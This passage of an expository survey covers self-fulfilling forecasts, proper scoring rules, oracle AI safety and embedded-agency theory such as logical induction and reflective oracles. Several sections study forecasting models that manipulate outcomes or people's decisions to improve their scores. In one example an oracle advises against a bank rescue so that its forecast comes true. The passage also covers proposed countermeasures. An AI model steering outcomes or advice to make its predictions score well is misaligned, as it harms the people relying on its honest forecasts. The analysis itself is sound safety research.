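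*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar bank-run example with fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 percent. It also considers forecasters that repeatedly fit the latest default rate as though it would not change. With the curve above, such a forecaster moves from the archive's 5 percent to 5.7, then 5.8, and settles at 5.9. If it starts at 55 percent, it climbs to 94. The starting point determines which fixed point it reaches, and the procedure does not search for one with a better score.

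### Good scores for wrong forecasts

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster who can't affect the outcome gets the best expected score only by reporting its true beliefs. Log loss, with its sign reversed, is strictly proper. But this guarantee no longer holds when the forecast affects the outcome. Let $L(p)$ be the expected log loss of publishing $p$. Its slope is

$$L'(p) = \frac{p - q(p)}{p(1-p)} - q'(p)\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

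The first term is the slope with the default rate held fixed, and the second comes from changing the default rate. At a fixed point the first term is zero. The second is zero only if $p = 0.5$ or if depositors ignore small changes in the forecast. At 0.059 the total slope is about 0.83, so a slightly lower forecast would have a lower loss. Understating the risk calms depositors and makes survival more certain, and for small understatements this lowers the loss by more than the inaccuracy raises it.

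| Forecaster | Published forecast | Resulting default rate | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the archive's rate | 5.0% | 5.7% | 0.218 |
| Reports the low fixed point | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0.224 |
| Reports the high fixed point | 94.1% | 94.1% | 0.224 |
| Minimises expected loss, low side | 3.4% | 5.3% | 0.212 |
| Minimises expected loss, high side | 96.6% | 94.7% | 0.212 |

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is the usual result. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are worlds with a single fixed point where some other forecast scores better, even if the world dampens the forecast's influence. If the reaction function is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth distribution, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is zero. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes,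 reporting the true probability is not optimal unless that probability is 0.5, whatever the penalty for being caught misreporting.

The errors can be large. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes, in which the probabilities depended linearly on the forecast. Under a quadratic score, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. For yes-or-no questions, a designer who knows a limit on how strongly the world reacts to the forecast can choose a proper scoring rule that makes this error as small as desired. Such rules would be hard to use because they make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others. With three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

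### What the archive leaves open

All five forecasters in the table could have learned from the same archive. Published accounts are dated, so a model could forecast 5 percent for every archived bank of this type and a different figure for a bank in 2027. Its forecast for 2027 would not affect its loss on the archive.

Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein analyse this problem for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, after supervised training on historical data. They distinguish consequence-blind oracles, which treat the rest of the world as fixed, from consequence-aware ones, which consider a prediction's effects when choosing it. Only one prediction is right for a consequence-blind oracle, whereas a consequence-aware one chooses its prediction and the resulting world together. Both types can fit the historical data equally well because no example includes an effect of the oracle's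 own prediction.

They find the same ambiguity in what an oracle might aim for. It could try to make each answer accurate, or to maximise accuracy over all the answers it will ever give, and so steer people towards easy questions. It could also aim for accuracy at the time of the forecast or in hindsight. Suppose the central bank later asks the forecaster whether to rescue a bank that it expected to fail. If the forecaster aims for accuracy in hindsight, it has a reason to advise against the rescue. The archive contains no such second questions, so it can't distinguish these two aims either.

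Hudson and Treutlein see one reason for optimism, which is that training might favour the simpler policy of reporting probability estimates honestly. A model that maximises its expected score must also calculate which report would score best. That extra step is unnecessary during training, because the honest report always scores best on settled outcomes. If a forecast of 80 percent and a forecast of 30 percent would each make itself true, a score-maximiser would pick 80, because the outcome is then more predictable. Honesty would not favour either forecast, so something else would have to determine which one the model reports.

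They nevertheless think that complete consequence-blindness is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training method that makes it more likely. How much this matters depends on the system. The central bank's model receives only a bank's accounts, and its training data contains no depositors who read forecasts, so it will very probably repeat the historical pattern. A large language model has been trained on text about bank runs and self-fulfilling prophecies, and the simplicity argument is weaker when reasoning about consequences is already useful for many of a system's tasks.

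The general problem, underspecification, is older than this debate. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Developers often treat these predictors as interchangeable, but the predictors can behave very differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues found examples in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics. They distinguished underspecification from a structural mismatch between training and deployment, because an underspecified pipeline could have returned a better predictor from the same data but had no criterion for selecting it.

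Later experiments with language models show more agreement between runs than this might suggest. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pretraining runs to five existing ones, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, varying the initial parameters and the order of the data. Training was highly consistent, apart from a few outlier runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far the next-token probabilities of differently seeded models diverged. During training, the models first became more alike, then sharply less alike. Larger models later converged again, but smaller models never did. The models also agreed less on rare words than on common ones.

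These results make it less likely that the random seed determines how a large model behaves in a new situation. But fifty models could all agree with each other and all be consequence-aware. Neither study tested forecasts that affect their own outcomes. The weaker agreement on rare words also suggests that consistency depends partly on how much evidence the data provides.

### Counterfactual oracles

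One way to make an oracle ignore its influence is to ask it what would happen if no one saw its prediction. Stuart Armstrong proposed hiding a small, random share of an oracle's predictions until the outcomes are known and training only on those. For example, the central bank could seal its forecasts for a few banks for twelve months and update the model using only those banks. Unlike the archive, the sealed cases would come from a world where people are used to reading forecasts. They would also arrive slowly, and the statisticians would have to discard the data from published forecasts.

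A sealed forecast also has to stay sealed. Hudson and Treutlein point out that operators who want an answer will probably ask again in different words. If the second answer is published and matches the first, the sealed forecast has affected its own outcome. Byrnes raises the same worry about hidden channels, and thinks postdiction may be safer for that reason.

Several counterfactual oracles can also recreate the fixed points between them. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask one about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own prediction but knows that people will read the other's. In the bank example, let a rating agency publish a forecast $p_B$ alongside the central bank's $p_A$, and suppose that depositors react to either one in the same way. The two forecasts are then consistent only if

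$$p_A = q(p_B), \qquad p_B = q(p_A)$$

Combining these gives $p_A = q(q(p_A))$. Because $q$ is increasing, the only solutions are the original three. If $q(p) > p$, then $q(q(p)) > q(p) > p$, and the same holds with the inequalities reversed. The oracles must therefore make the same forecast, either 5.9, 50 or 94.1 percent, even though each ignores its own influence.

A counterfactual in which the oracle doesn't exist fails for a similar reason, because people in that world would want to build a replacement. A counterfactual with no oracles at all would avoid this, but that world would be very unlike ours, and nobody knows how to train for it. Hudson and Treutlein also suggest replacing the oracle with a simple one whose answers are fixed in advance. If the replacement always answered 5 percent, the bank forecaster would answer $q(0.05)$, or about 5.7 percent. This is close to the low fixed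 point, but the forecaster wouldn't have searched for a fixed point to reach it.

### Fixed points without a model of oneself

Another possible safeguard, keeping a forecaster from representing itself, may not prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. A forecaster that doesn't represent itself as the central bank's model may still have learned that the central bank's forecasts usually come true. Suppose it predicts by drafting an account of the coming year and revising it until it is plausible. An account in which the central bank forecasts 20 percent and the default rate is 14 percent conflicts with what it has learned, so it changes one number to fit the other. The revised forecast changes how depositors would react, which requires another revision. The process can stop at a fixed point, where the two numbers agree, and the forecaster then outputs that number.

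Such a process won't always reach a fixed point, since fixing one inconsistency may create a worse one elsewhere. A forecaster that reasons only from causes to effects might not run the process at all. Hudson and Treutlein describe a related case where a consequence-blind oracle has an accurate model of the computer it runs on but doesn't identify that computer as its own. It may simulate the computer, which simulates another copy, and so on. If the innermost copy runs out of resources and returns the archive's 5 percent, the next copy out returns 5.7, the next 5.8, and each further layer comes closer to 5.9. Hudson and Treutlein consider this worrying but possibly safer than deliberate selection, because the oracle may not choose the fixed point to serve a goal.

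People can produce the same effect if they act on a learner's predictions and keep training it. Byrnes imagines investors who secretly watch a system learning to predict share prices. They buy when it predicts a rise, which pushes the price up, but do nothing when it predicts a fall, because they dislike betting against shares. The system's forecasts of rises are therefore confirmed more often than its forecasts of falls, and it gradually stops forecasting falls, even if it can't detect that anyone is watching.

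Byrnes suggests three ways to avoid this. Developers can stop training before anyone looks at the model, keep whatever people do in response to its predictions out of its future data, or tell the model that people looked and acted. If it is told this, the model can learn that the price rose because investors bought, although it may still make mistakes early on. Byrnes is also now less worried that a model might lower its estimate of an event merely because the consequences seem implausible. He expects learners to correct this error as they improve, like other errors of reasoning.

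### When past data reveals a forecast's effect

Telling a model about earlier forecasts means putting them in its dataset. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, work out when this is enough to learn their effect. Let $X$ be a bank's accounts, $\hat Y$ the forecast and $Y$ the outcome. The quantity of interest is

$$M(x,\hat y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y \mid X = x,\ \mathrm{do}(\hat Y = \hat y)\,\big]$$

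This is the average outcome for banks with accounts $x$ if someone set the forecast to $\hat y$, regardless of what the model would have predicted. We can't learn it from the archive that closed at the start of 2020, because no forecasts had been published by then.

Recording the forecasts wouldn't be enough by itself. An ordinary model always gives the same forecast for the same accounts, so the data can't show whether the accounts or the forecast caused the outcome. Suppose the outcome is $\alpha x + \beta\hat y$ and the published forecast was $\hat y = \xi x$. The records then determine only the sum $\alpha + \beta\xi$, so many combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fit them perfectly.

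Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three conditions that break this tie:

- The forecasts contain some randomness, so that similar banks receive different ones.
- The model that made the forecasts is more complex than the direct relation between accounts and outcomes. If the forecast was $\gamma x^2 + \xi x$ and the direct relation is a straight line, any curve in the outcomes must come from the forecast, and its size reveals $\beta$.
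- The forecasts take only a few values. If the central bank published only "safe" or "at risk", banks just on either side of the cut-off would be almost identical apart from the label, so a jump in defaults there would show the label's effect.

The second and third conditions also require the effects of the accounts and the forecast to add without interacting. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested all three conditions with real census records and simulated reactions to income forecasts. When none of the conditions held, giving the new model the old forecasts increased its errors. When any one held, the new model did about as well as one trained directly on data from the new deployment. A small amount of randomness was enough to get this result.

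The central bank could therefore add a little noise to its published forecasts and learn how depositors respond. But noise around 6 percent reveals the curve only near 6 percent, and wouldn't show that another fixed point exists at 94 percent. Larger random changes would be more informative, but could destroy a sound bank. The method also assumes that a forecast about one bank doesn't affect another, though a run on one bank can frighten depositors elsewhere.

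A fixed dataset can thus contain evidence of how forecasts change outcomes, if it includes earlier forecasts that varied in the right way. Michael argues more generally in *Introspective Forecasting* (2015) that learning can resolve the paradox of self-defeating predictions, using a setting where the world's state records each prediction before the learned rule is applied. Evidence of how forecasts change outcomes would also help a consequence-aware model choose which outcome to bring about.

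### Accurate models that harm patients

A forecast can do harm without any such choice by the model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) studies models that help doctors decide whom to treat. Doctors sometimes withhold a scarce or burdensome treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome. In small cell lung cancer, for example, they use prognostic scores partly to avoid treating patients who seem unlikely to benefit.

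A hypothetical hospital has two groups of 100 patients. Every patient used to receive the treatment, and 70 in group A and 40 in group B survived. A model trained on these records correctly forecasts survival rates of 70 and 40 percent. The hospital then treats only patients whose forecast is above 50 percent. Group A's survival rate stays the same, but group B's falls to 20 percent without treatment.

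The hospital checks the model using the AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Twenty more patients have died, yet the AUC rises from about 0.65 to 0.75 because the decision to withhold treatment widened the gap in survival between the groups.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such cases form a substantial class. Their proof assumes a single yes-or-no feature, an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one, and an unchanged mix of patients. If doctors start treating high-risk patients and the treatment works, those patients' results move closer to everyone else's. The model then ranks patients less well, so its AUC falls even though patients have benefited. Interpreting the AUC therefore requires knowing the earlier treatment policy and how doctors use the forecast.

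Calibration, the match between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, gives a different signal. If a model was calibrated on the historical data and remains calibrated after deployment, it either changed no treatment decisions or changed only decisions that made no difference. In the invented hospital, group B's forecast is 40 percent and its survival rate is 20 percent, so a calibration check would reveal a change. But a model that saved 20 patients would also lose calibration. If the hospital retrained on the new records, the next model would forecast 20 percent for group B, the doctors would keep withholding treatment, and the forecast would be calibrated again, so the check would no longer reveal the harm.

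The model in this example is consequence-blind, and every number it learned from the original archive was correct. A consequence-blind forecaster would not choose among self-fulfilling outcomes, but doctors or depositors can still produce one by acting on the forecast.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson lists four ways a model might come to exploit its influence even though nobody trains it to. The model might search for the prediction with the best expected score. Selection other than gradient descent, such as population-based training or competition between companies, might favour models that exploit their influence. The model might generalise from historical data to a setting where its predictions affect the outcome. Or developers might build powerful models by a method that doesn't use gradients. A fixed dataset can remove the selection pressure during training, but it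 leaves the first and third possibilities open for the finished model.

A common proposal is to ask for a separate forecast for each action people might take in response. This removes the forecast's influence on the outcome once the action is known, but gives the forecaster an incentive to influence which action they take. Hudson repeats a 2010 example by Othman and Sandholm that can be adapted to the central bank. Suppose a struggling bank has a 50 percent chance of survival with an emergency loan and a 25 percent chance after a forced merger. An honest forecaster leads officials to choose the loan and has an expected log loss of 0.693. If it instead claims that the loan gives only a 20 percent chance, officials choose the merger, and its honest forecast for the merger has an expected loss of 0.562. Othman and Sandholm proved that if officials always choose the option that looks best, no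 scoring rule that treats all actions and outcomes alike can avoid this problem with a single forecaster.

Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters and gives each one its ordinary score minus the average score of the others. A more predictable action then gives no forecaster an advantage, because it raises all their scores equally. In the bank example, suppose officials believe the more favourable of the two forecasts for each option. If one forecaster says 20 percent for the loan and the other honestly says 50, the officials choose the loan, and the liar scores about 0.22 below its rival. If both lie, either one can gain 0.22 by telling the truth. Hudson proves that honesty is an equilibrium, that officials choose the best action in every equilibrium, and that among rules that treat all actions and outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind achieve this. The proof assumes that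 all the forecasters know the true probabilities.

Hudson tested the idea with small networks that forecast eight outcomes for each of eight actions. When training rewarded the effect of a forecast on the choice of action, the networks became more accurate about the chosen action and much less accurate overall. Zero-sum scoring prevented this. Pretraining on historical data made no major difference, so it didn't protect the networks from a later incentive to manipulate.

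In a second experiment, Hudson took networks that had already learned to manipulate and trained them as though on historical data, with no gradient passing through the choice of action. This reduced the manipulation, but zero-sum scoring between two slightly different versions of the same network reduced it faster and further. When the two versions were identical, zero-sum scoring worked about as well as the historical-style training, because the gradients were nearly the same. On a closed archive, a rival's score is also a constant when the forecaster's gradient is computed, so joint scoring would give the central bank no new protection until the bank began to score forecasts that officials had acted on.

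## A learner smaller than its world and uncertain about its own computations

Sealed forecasts, noisy publication and joint scoring all deal with people who act on what a forecaster reports. Suppose the statisticians lock the finished model in a safe so that nobody can act on its forecasts, and the archive stays as it was at the start of 2020. The model still has to summarise a banking system in a limited number of parameters and finish each forecast in a limited number of arithmetic steps. It has these limits because it is a small physical object, so closing the archive does not relax them.

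### When no setting of the parameters is right

These limits matter first for realizability, the assumption that the true process is among the learner's hypotheses. In the Bayesian version that Demski and Garrabrant describe, the learner's prior must give the true environment at least some probability. A supervised learner needs a weaker assumption. The central bank's problem is realizable if some $\theta$ gives $f_\theta(x) = P(y=1 \mid x)$ for every set of accounts $x$, even if the model doesn't represent depositors, borrowers or finance ministers. But $P(y=1 \mid x)$ depends on everything those people do, and there is no reason to expect a particular network to be able to compute it.

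Suppose the statisticians code banks as size 1, 2 or 3 and fit a model whose log-odds of default must be a straight line in size. The true default rates are 10 percent for small and large banks and 2 percent for medium-sized ones. With equal numbers of each size, the best straight line is flat, and the model forecasts 7.3 percent for every bank, even with ten million more rows of data.

Learning theory has a weaker guarantee for such cases, which theorists call agnostic because it assumes nothing about the true process except that the rows are independent draws from it. Suppose the statisticians choose from a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ of models the one with the fewest errors on $N$ rows. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its true error rate exceeds that of the best model in the set by at most

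$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)}{2N}}$$

For a million models, 12,000 rows and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 5.4 percentage points. The figure would be higher for real bank records than the formula gives, because one crisis can cause forty banks to fail in the same year, which makes the rows far from independent.

A Bayesian learner has a similar guarantee that doesn't need independence. Demski and Garrabrant compare its hypotheses to experts and its probabilities to its trust in each of them. If $\pi(h)$ is the initial trust in expert $h$, the learner gives any data $e$ a probability of at least $\pi(h)\,h(e)$, so

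$$-\ln P(e) \;\le\; -\ln h(e) + \ln\frac{1}{\pi(h)}$$

If a learner gives a thousand experts equal initial weight, its total log loss exceeds the best expert's by at most $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$, no matter how much data there is. Over 12,000 rows, that is less than 0.001 per row.

These guarantees concern loss relative to the best available model, which may itself be poor. The flat forecast of 7.3 percent satisfies both, although it overstates the risk of medium-sized banks more than threefold. Demski and Garrabrant note that without realizability, the learner's beliefs may also oscillate forever, its probabilities may not be calibrated, and its estimates of averages, hidden variables or causal structure may be badly wrong.

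The oscillation is easy to reproduce with a fair coin and a learner that has only two hypotheses, that heads comes up 60 percent of the time or 40 percent. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60 percent by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 flips, a lead of 100 heads over tails is only one standard deviation from even, but it makes the odds about $4 \times 10^{17}$ to one. If the flipping continues, tails will eventually overtake heads, and the learner will become just as sure of the other false hypothesis. Its total loss never exceeds that of the better hypothesis by more than $\ln 2$. Training on a fixed dataset stops this process at an arbitrary point, so two datasets from the same source could yield opposite models, each with apparently overwhelming support.

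AIXI's prior includes every computable process, so it is hard to find a world it leaves out. But this makes the learner far larger than any world it could learn about, whereas an embedded agent is smaller than its world. For a learner of realistic size, fixing the data doesn't remove the difficulty, which appears in the example as a loss that more rows don't reduce.

### Facts that follow from the input

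A learner could have the right hypothesis and still be unable to use it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that knows the true physics and initial conditions of its universe but can work out their consequences only very roughly. The agent is uncertain only about what follows from what it knows. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, describe this logical uncertainty as uncertainty about sentences whose truth nobody has calculated. They ask for an algorithm that assigns probabilities to these sentences within a limited running time.

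Standard probability theory can't represent this kind of doubt. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is a 7. Then $1+1=2$ implies that it is a 7, because a true mathematical statement follows from any statement. Under the laws of probability, a consequence is at least as probable as its premise. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of $1+1=2$, even if it hasn't calculated the digit.

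In supervised learning, by contrast, logical uncertainty comes up all the time. Suppose each input is a pair of 20-digit numbers, and a calculator supplies the label, which is the 20th digit of their product, counting from the right. The label involves no chance, but it depends on 210 products of single digits and all their carries, while a typical network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each forecast. The last digit depends on only one of these products, so a modest network might become nearly certain of it while learning nothing useful about the 20th.

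If all ten digits are about equally common in the 20th place, a network that gives each digit 10 percent has an expected log loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. A network that puts 91 percent on one digit and 1 percent on each of the others is right a tenth of the time and has an expected loss of about 4.15. Training therefore pushes the network towards 10 percent on each digit, even though anyone who did the multiplication would give one digit 100 percent.

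Log loss corrects overconfidence in the same way at every level. Suppose a network assigns a probability of 90 percent to each of a thousand statements, of which 700 are true. Its average loss on them is 0.765, but would be 0.611 if it had assigned 70 percent. So if a network has reached its lowest expected loss, and could have changed this group of forecasts without affecting the others, the group must be calibrated.

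This applies only to questions drawn from the same distribution as the training questions. A network calibrated on 20-digit numbers may be very overconfident on 30-digit ones. A large network may also memorise the archive and assign 100 percent probability to every recorded label, which makes it calibrated on those rows but overconfident on new ones. Even a calibrated network can have learned very little. A network that gave 10 percent probability to each possible last digit would be calibrated, despite missing the easiest pattern in the data.

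### Beliefs that no quick trader can exploit

Demski and Garrabrant explain why it works badly to start with a prior over mathematical statements and condition on each theorem as someone proves it. No computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory, so a computable prior contains no correct hypothesis. Realizability fails again, and the learner's beliefs swing wildly as it conditions on true theorems.

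*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a way to avoid the swings. Its reasoner revises its probabilities every day while a slow process proves theorems. The paper treats the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true. A reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no polynomial-time trading strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount. The paper also constructs an algorithm that meets this criterion.

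For example, suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but runs longer for each successive input, and let the $n$th sentence be the claim that its $n$th output is one of these three numbers. If the reasoner kept pricing such sentences below 95 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the program to finish and collect a dollar, making at least 5 cents each time. The criterion rules out such unlimited profit, so the price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ must approach a dollar, even if the program needs centuries more to confirm it. The price of "this digit is a 7" approaches ten cents for very late digits of $\pi$ if no quick method predicts them.

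A logical inductor and the network trained on products therefore both end up giving about 10 percent to each possible value of a digit they can't compute, but the inductor's guarantee is much broader. It covers every sequence of sentences that a quick program can write out, not just questions that resemble the training examples. The inductor's probabilities also become consistent with one another in the limit. A network trained only on questions about single digits, however, might give 60 percent to "the digit is even" and 60 percent to "the digit is odd" without any increase in its loss.

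However, the inductor's guarantee holds only after enough days have passed, and Garrabrant and colleagues give no useful limit on how many. They consider the algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. The algorithm also relies on an endless supply of new theorems, whereas an archive of computed labels ends at row $N$.

Even measuring calibration is difficult for logical facts. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine sentences grouped in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where one unpredictable digit of $\pi$ makes all the sentences in a cluster true or all of them false. A reasoner should give each sentence a probability of 50 percent. But partway through a cluster of true sentences, it may have given 50 percent to a billion sentences that were nearly all true, so it looks badly calibrated. Archives can contain similar clusters. If 3,000 of 12,000 arithmetic problems depend on the same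 hard intermediate result, they provide hardly more evidence about the network's calibration than a single problem would.

Fixing the data therefore doesn't remove logical uncertainty. In the multiplication example, this uncertainty is the loss of 2.30. More rows will reduce that loss only if they help the network find a method it has enough arithmetic steps to carry out.

### A label that contradicts the answer

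A harder problem arises when the label depends on the learner's answer. If a model must answer yes or no, and the correct answer is always the opposite of its answer, the model is wrong every time, regardless of its size or how long it trains. Switching to probabilities doesn't help a deterministic model. If the label is 0 for any forecast above 0.5 and 1 otherwise, no forecast is correct, as with the intensive care unit's patients.

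Demski and Garrabrant compare this problem to mapping a road that is still being built, when the builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. An archive that closed before training is like a road that was finished before the map was drawn. The model's current parameters can't affect the labels, so no label can depend on the model's prediction in a way that contradicts it during training.

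An archive could still contain labels that are the opposite of an *earlier* model's answers. These cause no paradox, since a new model could learn to imitate the old one and reverse its answers. The paradox would return if the training program recomputed the labels from the current model before every update. It can also arise in use, because anyone can ask the finished model, "Will you answer no to this question?" The model's training may have included essays about the liar paradox, but never a question whose correct answer depended on the model's own reply.

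Fixed data also makes realizability a safer assumption. Demski and Garrabrant observe that in machine learning the assumption may be unrealistic but usually isn't contradictory. It may be contradictory when players try to predict each other. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates this with Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can read each other's code and predict each other perfectly. If one plays heads, the other picks the side that beats heads, but the first would have foreseen this and played tails. If each instead runs the other's code to predict it, neither ever finishes.

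Fallenstein and colleagues escape the contradiction by randomising. A reflective oracle $O$ answers questions about programs that can themselves consult $O$. Given a program $M$ that outputs 0 or 1 and a probability $p$, it must answer 1 if $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, and 0 if that probability is less than $p$. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. The liar paradox becomes the program

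$$M() = 1 - O(M,\, 0.5)$$

which asks the oracle about itself and returns the opposite. Suppose the oracle answers 1 with probability $r$, so that $M$ outputs 1 with probability $1-r$. If $r$ were below one half, $M$ would output 1 more than half the time, and the oracle would have to answer 1 always. If $r$ were above one half, it would have to answer 0 always. That leaves only $r = 0.5$, when $M$ outputs 1 exactly half the time and the oracle may answer either way. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle handles all such questions at once. Agents that use it to choose their moves play a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. In Matching Pennies, they play heads half the time.

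Randomising makes the probability correct, but it doesn't help anyone guess the individual outcome. Each call to the oracle is independent, so a forecaster who consults it separately about $M$ will be right only half the time. If the label is the opposite of the answer the model has just given, even a randomising model is always wrong. Similarly, a language model that samples its words could correctly assign probability 0.5 to answering yes, but its answer will still be wrong if someone waits for it and then sets the label to the opposite.

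Reflective oracles also assume unlimited computing power, so they don't help with the 20th digit of a product. But Wyeth and Hutter point out that one of these oracles is limit-computable, meaning a program can approximate the oracle's answers better and better, but there is no way to tell when it has finished. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses such oracles to stop the regress among players who reason about each other's reasoning. It cites Vizzini in *The Princess Bride*, who tries to work out which cup Westley has poisoned from what Westley thinks Vizzini thinks of him.

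### Questions about a model's own accuracy

Most questions about a model's own answers involve no contradiction. For example, "Will you get this multiplication right?" is a question about a computation like any other, and an honest reply needn't change the result. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors develop accurate beliefs even about their own current probabilities.

Developers can turn such questions into a fixed dataset by recording a frozen model's answers to 10,000 problems and marking each one right or wrong. They then fine-tune the model to state its probability of being right. Log loss rewards calibration on these labels as on any others, but the labels describe the model before fine-tuning. Suppose it solved 60 percent of the problems then, and fine-tuning raises this to 75 percent. The loss is still lowest if the model reports 60 percent on average, so training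 teaches it to understate its accuracy by 15 percentage points. Fine-tuning doesn't make records of banks in 2009 out of date in this way. Developers can avoid the mismatch by keeping the parameters that produce the answers frozen and training only a separate output for confidence.

A model can also be well calibrated about its answers without much insight into itself. It might have learned that answers to long multiplications are usually wrong, which a different model could learn from the same records. The model would show evidence of self-knowledge only if it predicted its own errors better than an equally capable model that had seen the same answers.

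### A universal predictor that doesn't learn to copy

Unlimited computing power would solve the multiplication problem, but it wouldn't guarantee that a predictor learns every simple rule in its data. Solomonoff induction predicts with the same length-weighted programs that AIXI uses. If a computable process generates the whole sequence, its predictions converge to the true probabilities. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) studies the case where only part of the sequence follows a computable rule.

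Lattimore and colleagues had supervised learning in mind. The training data for a character recogniser can be written as $x_1y_1x_2y_2x_3y_3\ldots$, where each image $x_i$ comes before its label $y_i$. A fairly simple rule probably gives the label for an image, but the images may not come from any simple, or even computable, process. In their test case, the images are arbitrary bits and each label is a copy of the bit before it, as in 00 11 00 00 11. A child would soon learn to predict every second bit, but they proved that for some sequences of this kind, Solomonoff's predictor never converges to certainty about the copied bits.

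The cause is programs that halt, or loop forever, without printing another bit. These programs keep their weight, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to less than 1, and the remainder is in effect the probability that the sequence ends here. An adversary can choose the free bits to keep this remainder from vanishing. For each free bit, he runs more and more programs until those that print one particular bit next have a total weight above a small threshold, then picks the other bit. Each choice eliminates some of the programs that would have printed another bit. After finitely many choices, most of the remaining weight belongs to programs that print nothing more. The adversary can't know when he has reached that point, and the sequence he builds is uncomputable.

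The failure is limited, because the probability of the correct copy always stays above some positive constant. Suppose the predictor gives 0.6 to the correct bit, 0.001 to the wrong one and 0.399 to the sequence ending. Normalisation divides the first two by their sum, which raises the probability of the correct bit to 0.998. Lattimore and colleagues proved that, with this correction, the predictor becomes certain of any bits that a computable rule determines, however erratic the other bits are.

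Wyeth and Hutter applied these theorems to agents. The free bits become an agent's actions and the copies become its percepts, so the environment simply returns each action as a percept. Their variant, joint AIXI, predicts both actions and percepts with a single universal distribution. If an adversary picks the actions, the probability this distribution assigns to the whole percept history, given the actions, tends to zero. AIXI's usual distribution takes the actions as given instead of predicting them, and the probability it assigns to the same history stays above a positive constant.

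The joint distribution does worse because it also weights hypotheses by how well they predict the actions. A hypothesis that contains the copying rule but gives each action a probability of one half loses half its weight at every step, while a program that has happened to print the right actions so far, and is about to stop, loses none. Normalisation again solves the problem if the environment is deterministic, because the probability of the correct next percept then tends to 1. It is an open question whether normalisation also works for environments that involve chance.

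Wyeth and Hutter assume adversarial actions because AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses can represent. A deployed joint AIXI would pick its own actions and might never pick a harmful sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

These theorems also apply to a passive learner. The original version involves no actions, and the whole sequence could have been fixed before the predictor read its first bit. The difficulty comes from having to explain the inputs as well as the labels. The central bank's forecaster avoids it by taking the accounts as given and predicting only defaults. A language model in pretraining faces it, because it predicts the questions in its text as well as the answers. But its next-token probabilities always add up to 1, so it can't lose probability to programs that stop, and the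 failure that Lattimore and colleagues found doesn't apply to it.

Normalised prediction can still be slow. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, note that the positive theorem of 2011 depended on a proof cited as a private communication, of which they could find no public version. They prove convergence rates of their own. If a program of $k$ bits can check the rule, the squared errors on the bits it fixes have a finite sum, although their bound on that sum grows exponentially with $k$. The errors themselves can add up to more than any limit, though very slowly. (Similarly, $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \cdots$ is infinite, while the squares of these terms add up to about 1.64.)

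For classifiers that run within a fixed time limit, the bound on the squared errors is only polynomial in $k$, however complicated the inputs are. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour ones, where the rule is short but any realistic model of films would be very complex. Yet even if the correct label is always 0, the total error exceeds any fixed limit on some lists of inputs. The total stays bounded with a different universal probability, which takes the inputs as given.

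### Agents that include themselves among their hypotheses

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) keeps joint prediction but enlarges the set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a "universe" containing both the agent and its surroundings, so the agent has to learn about itself the same way it learns about everything else. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge to the truth, even if that universe contains other agents that keep learning and changing.

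Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. An ordinary AIXI can't meet it, because AIXI is uncomputable and all its hypotheses are computable. Meulemans and colleagues meet it by building their hypotheses with reflective oracles, so that an agent that uses the oracle can represent itself. Such agents can predict one another consistently, without an infinite regress of predictions about each other's predictions.

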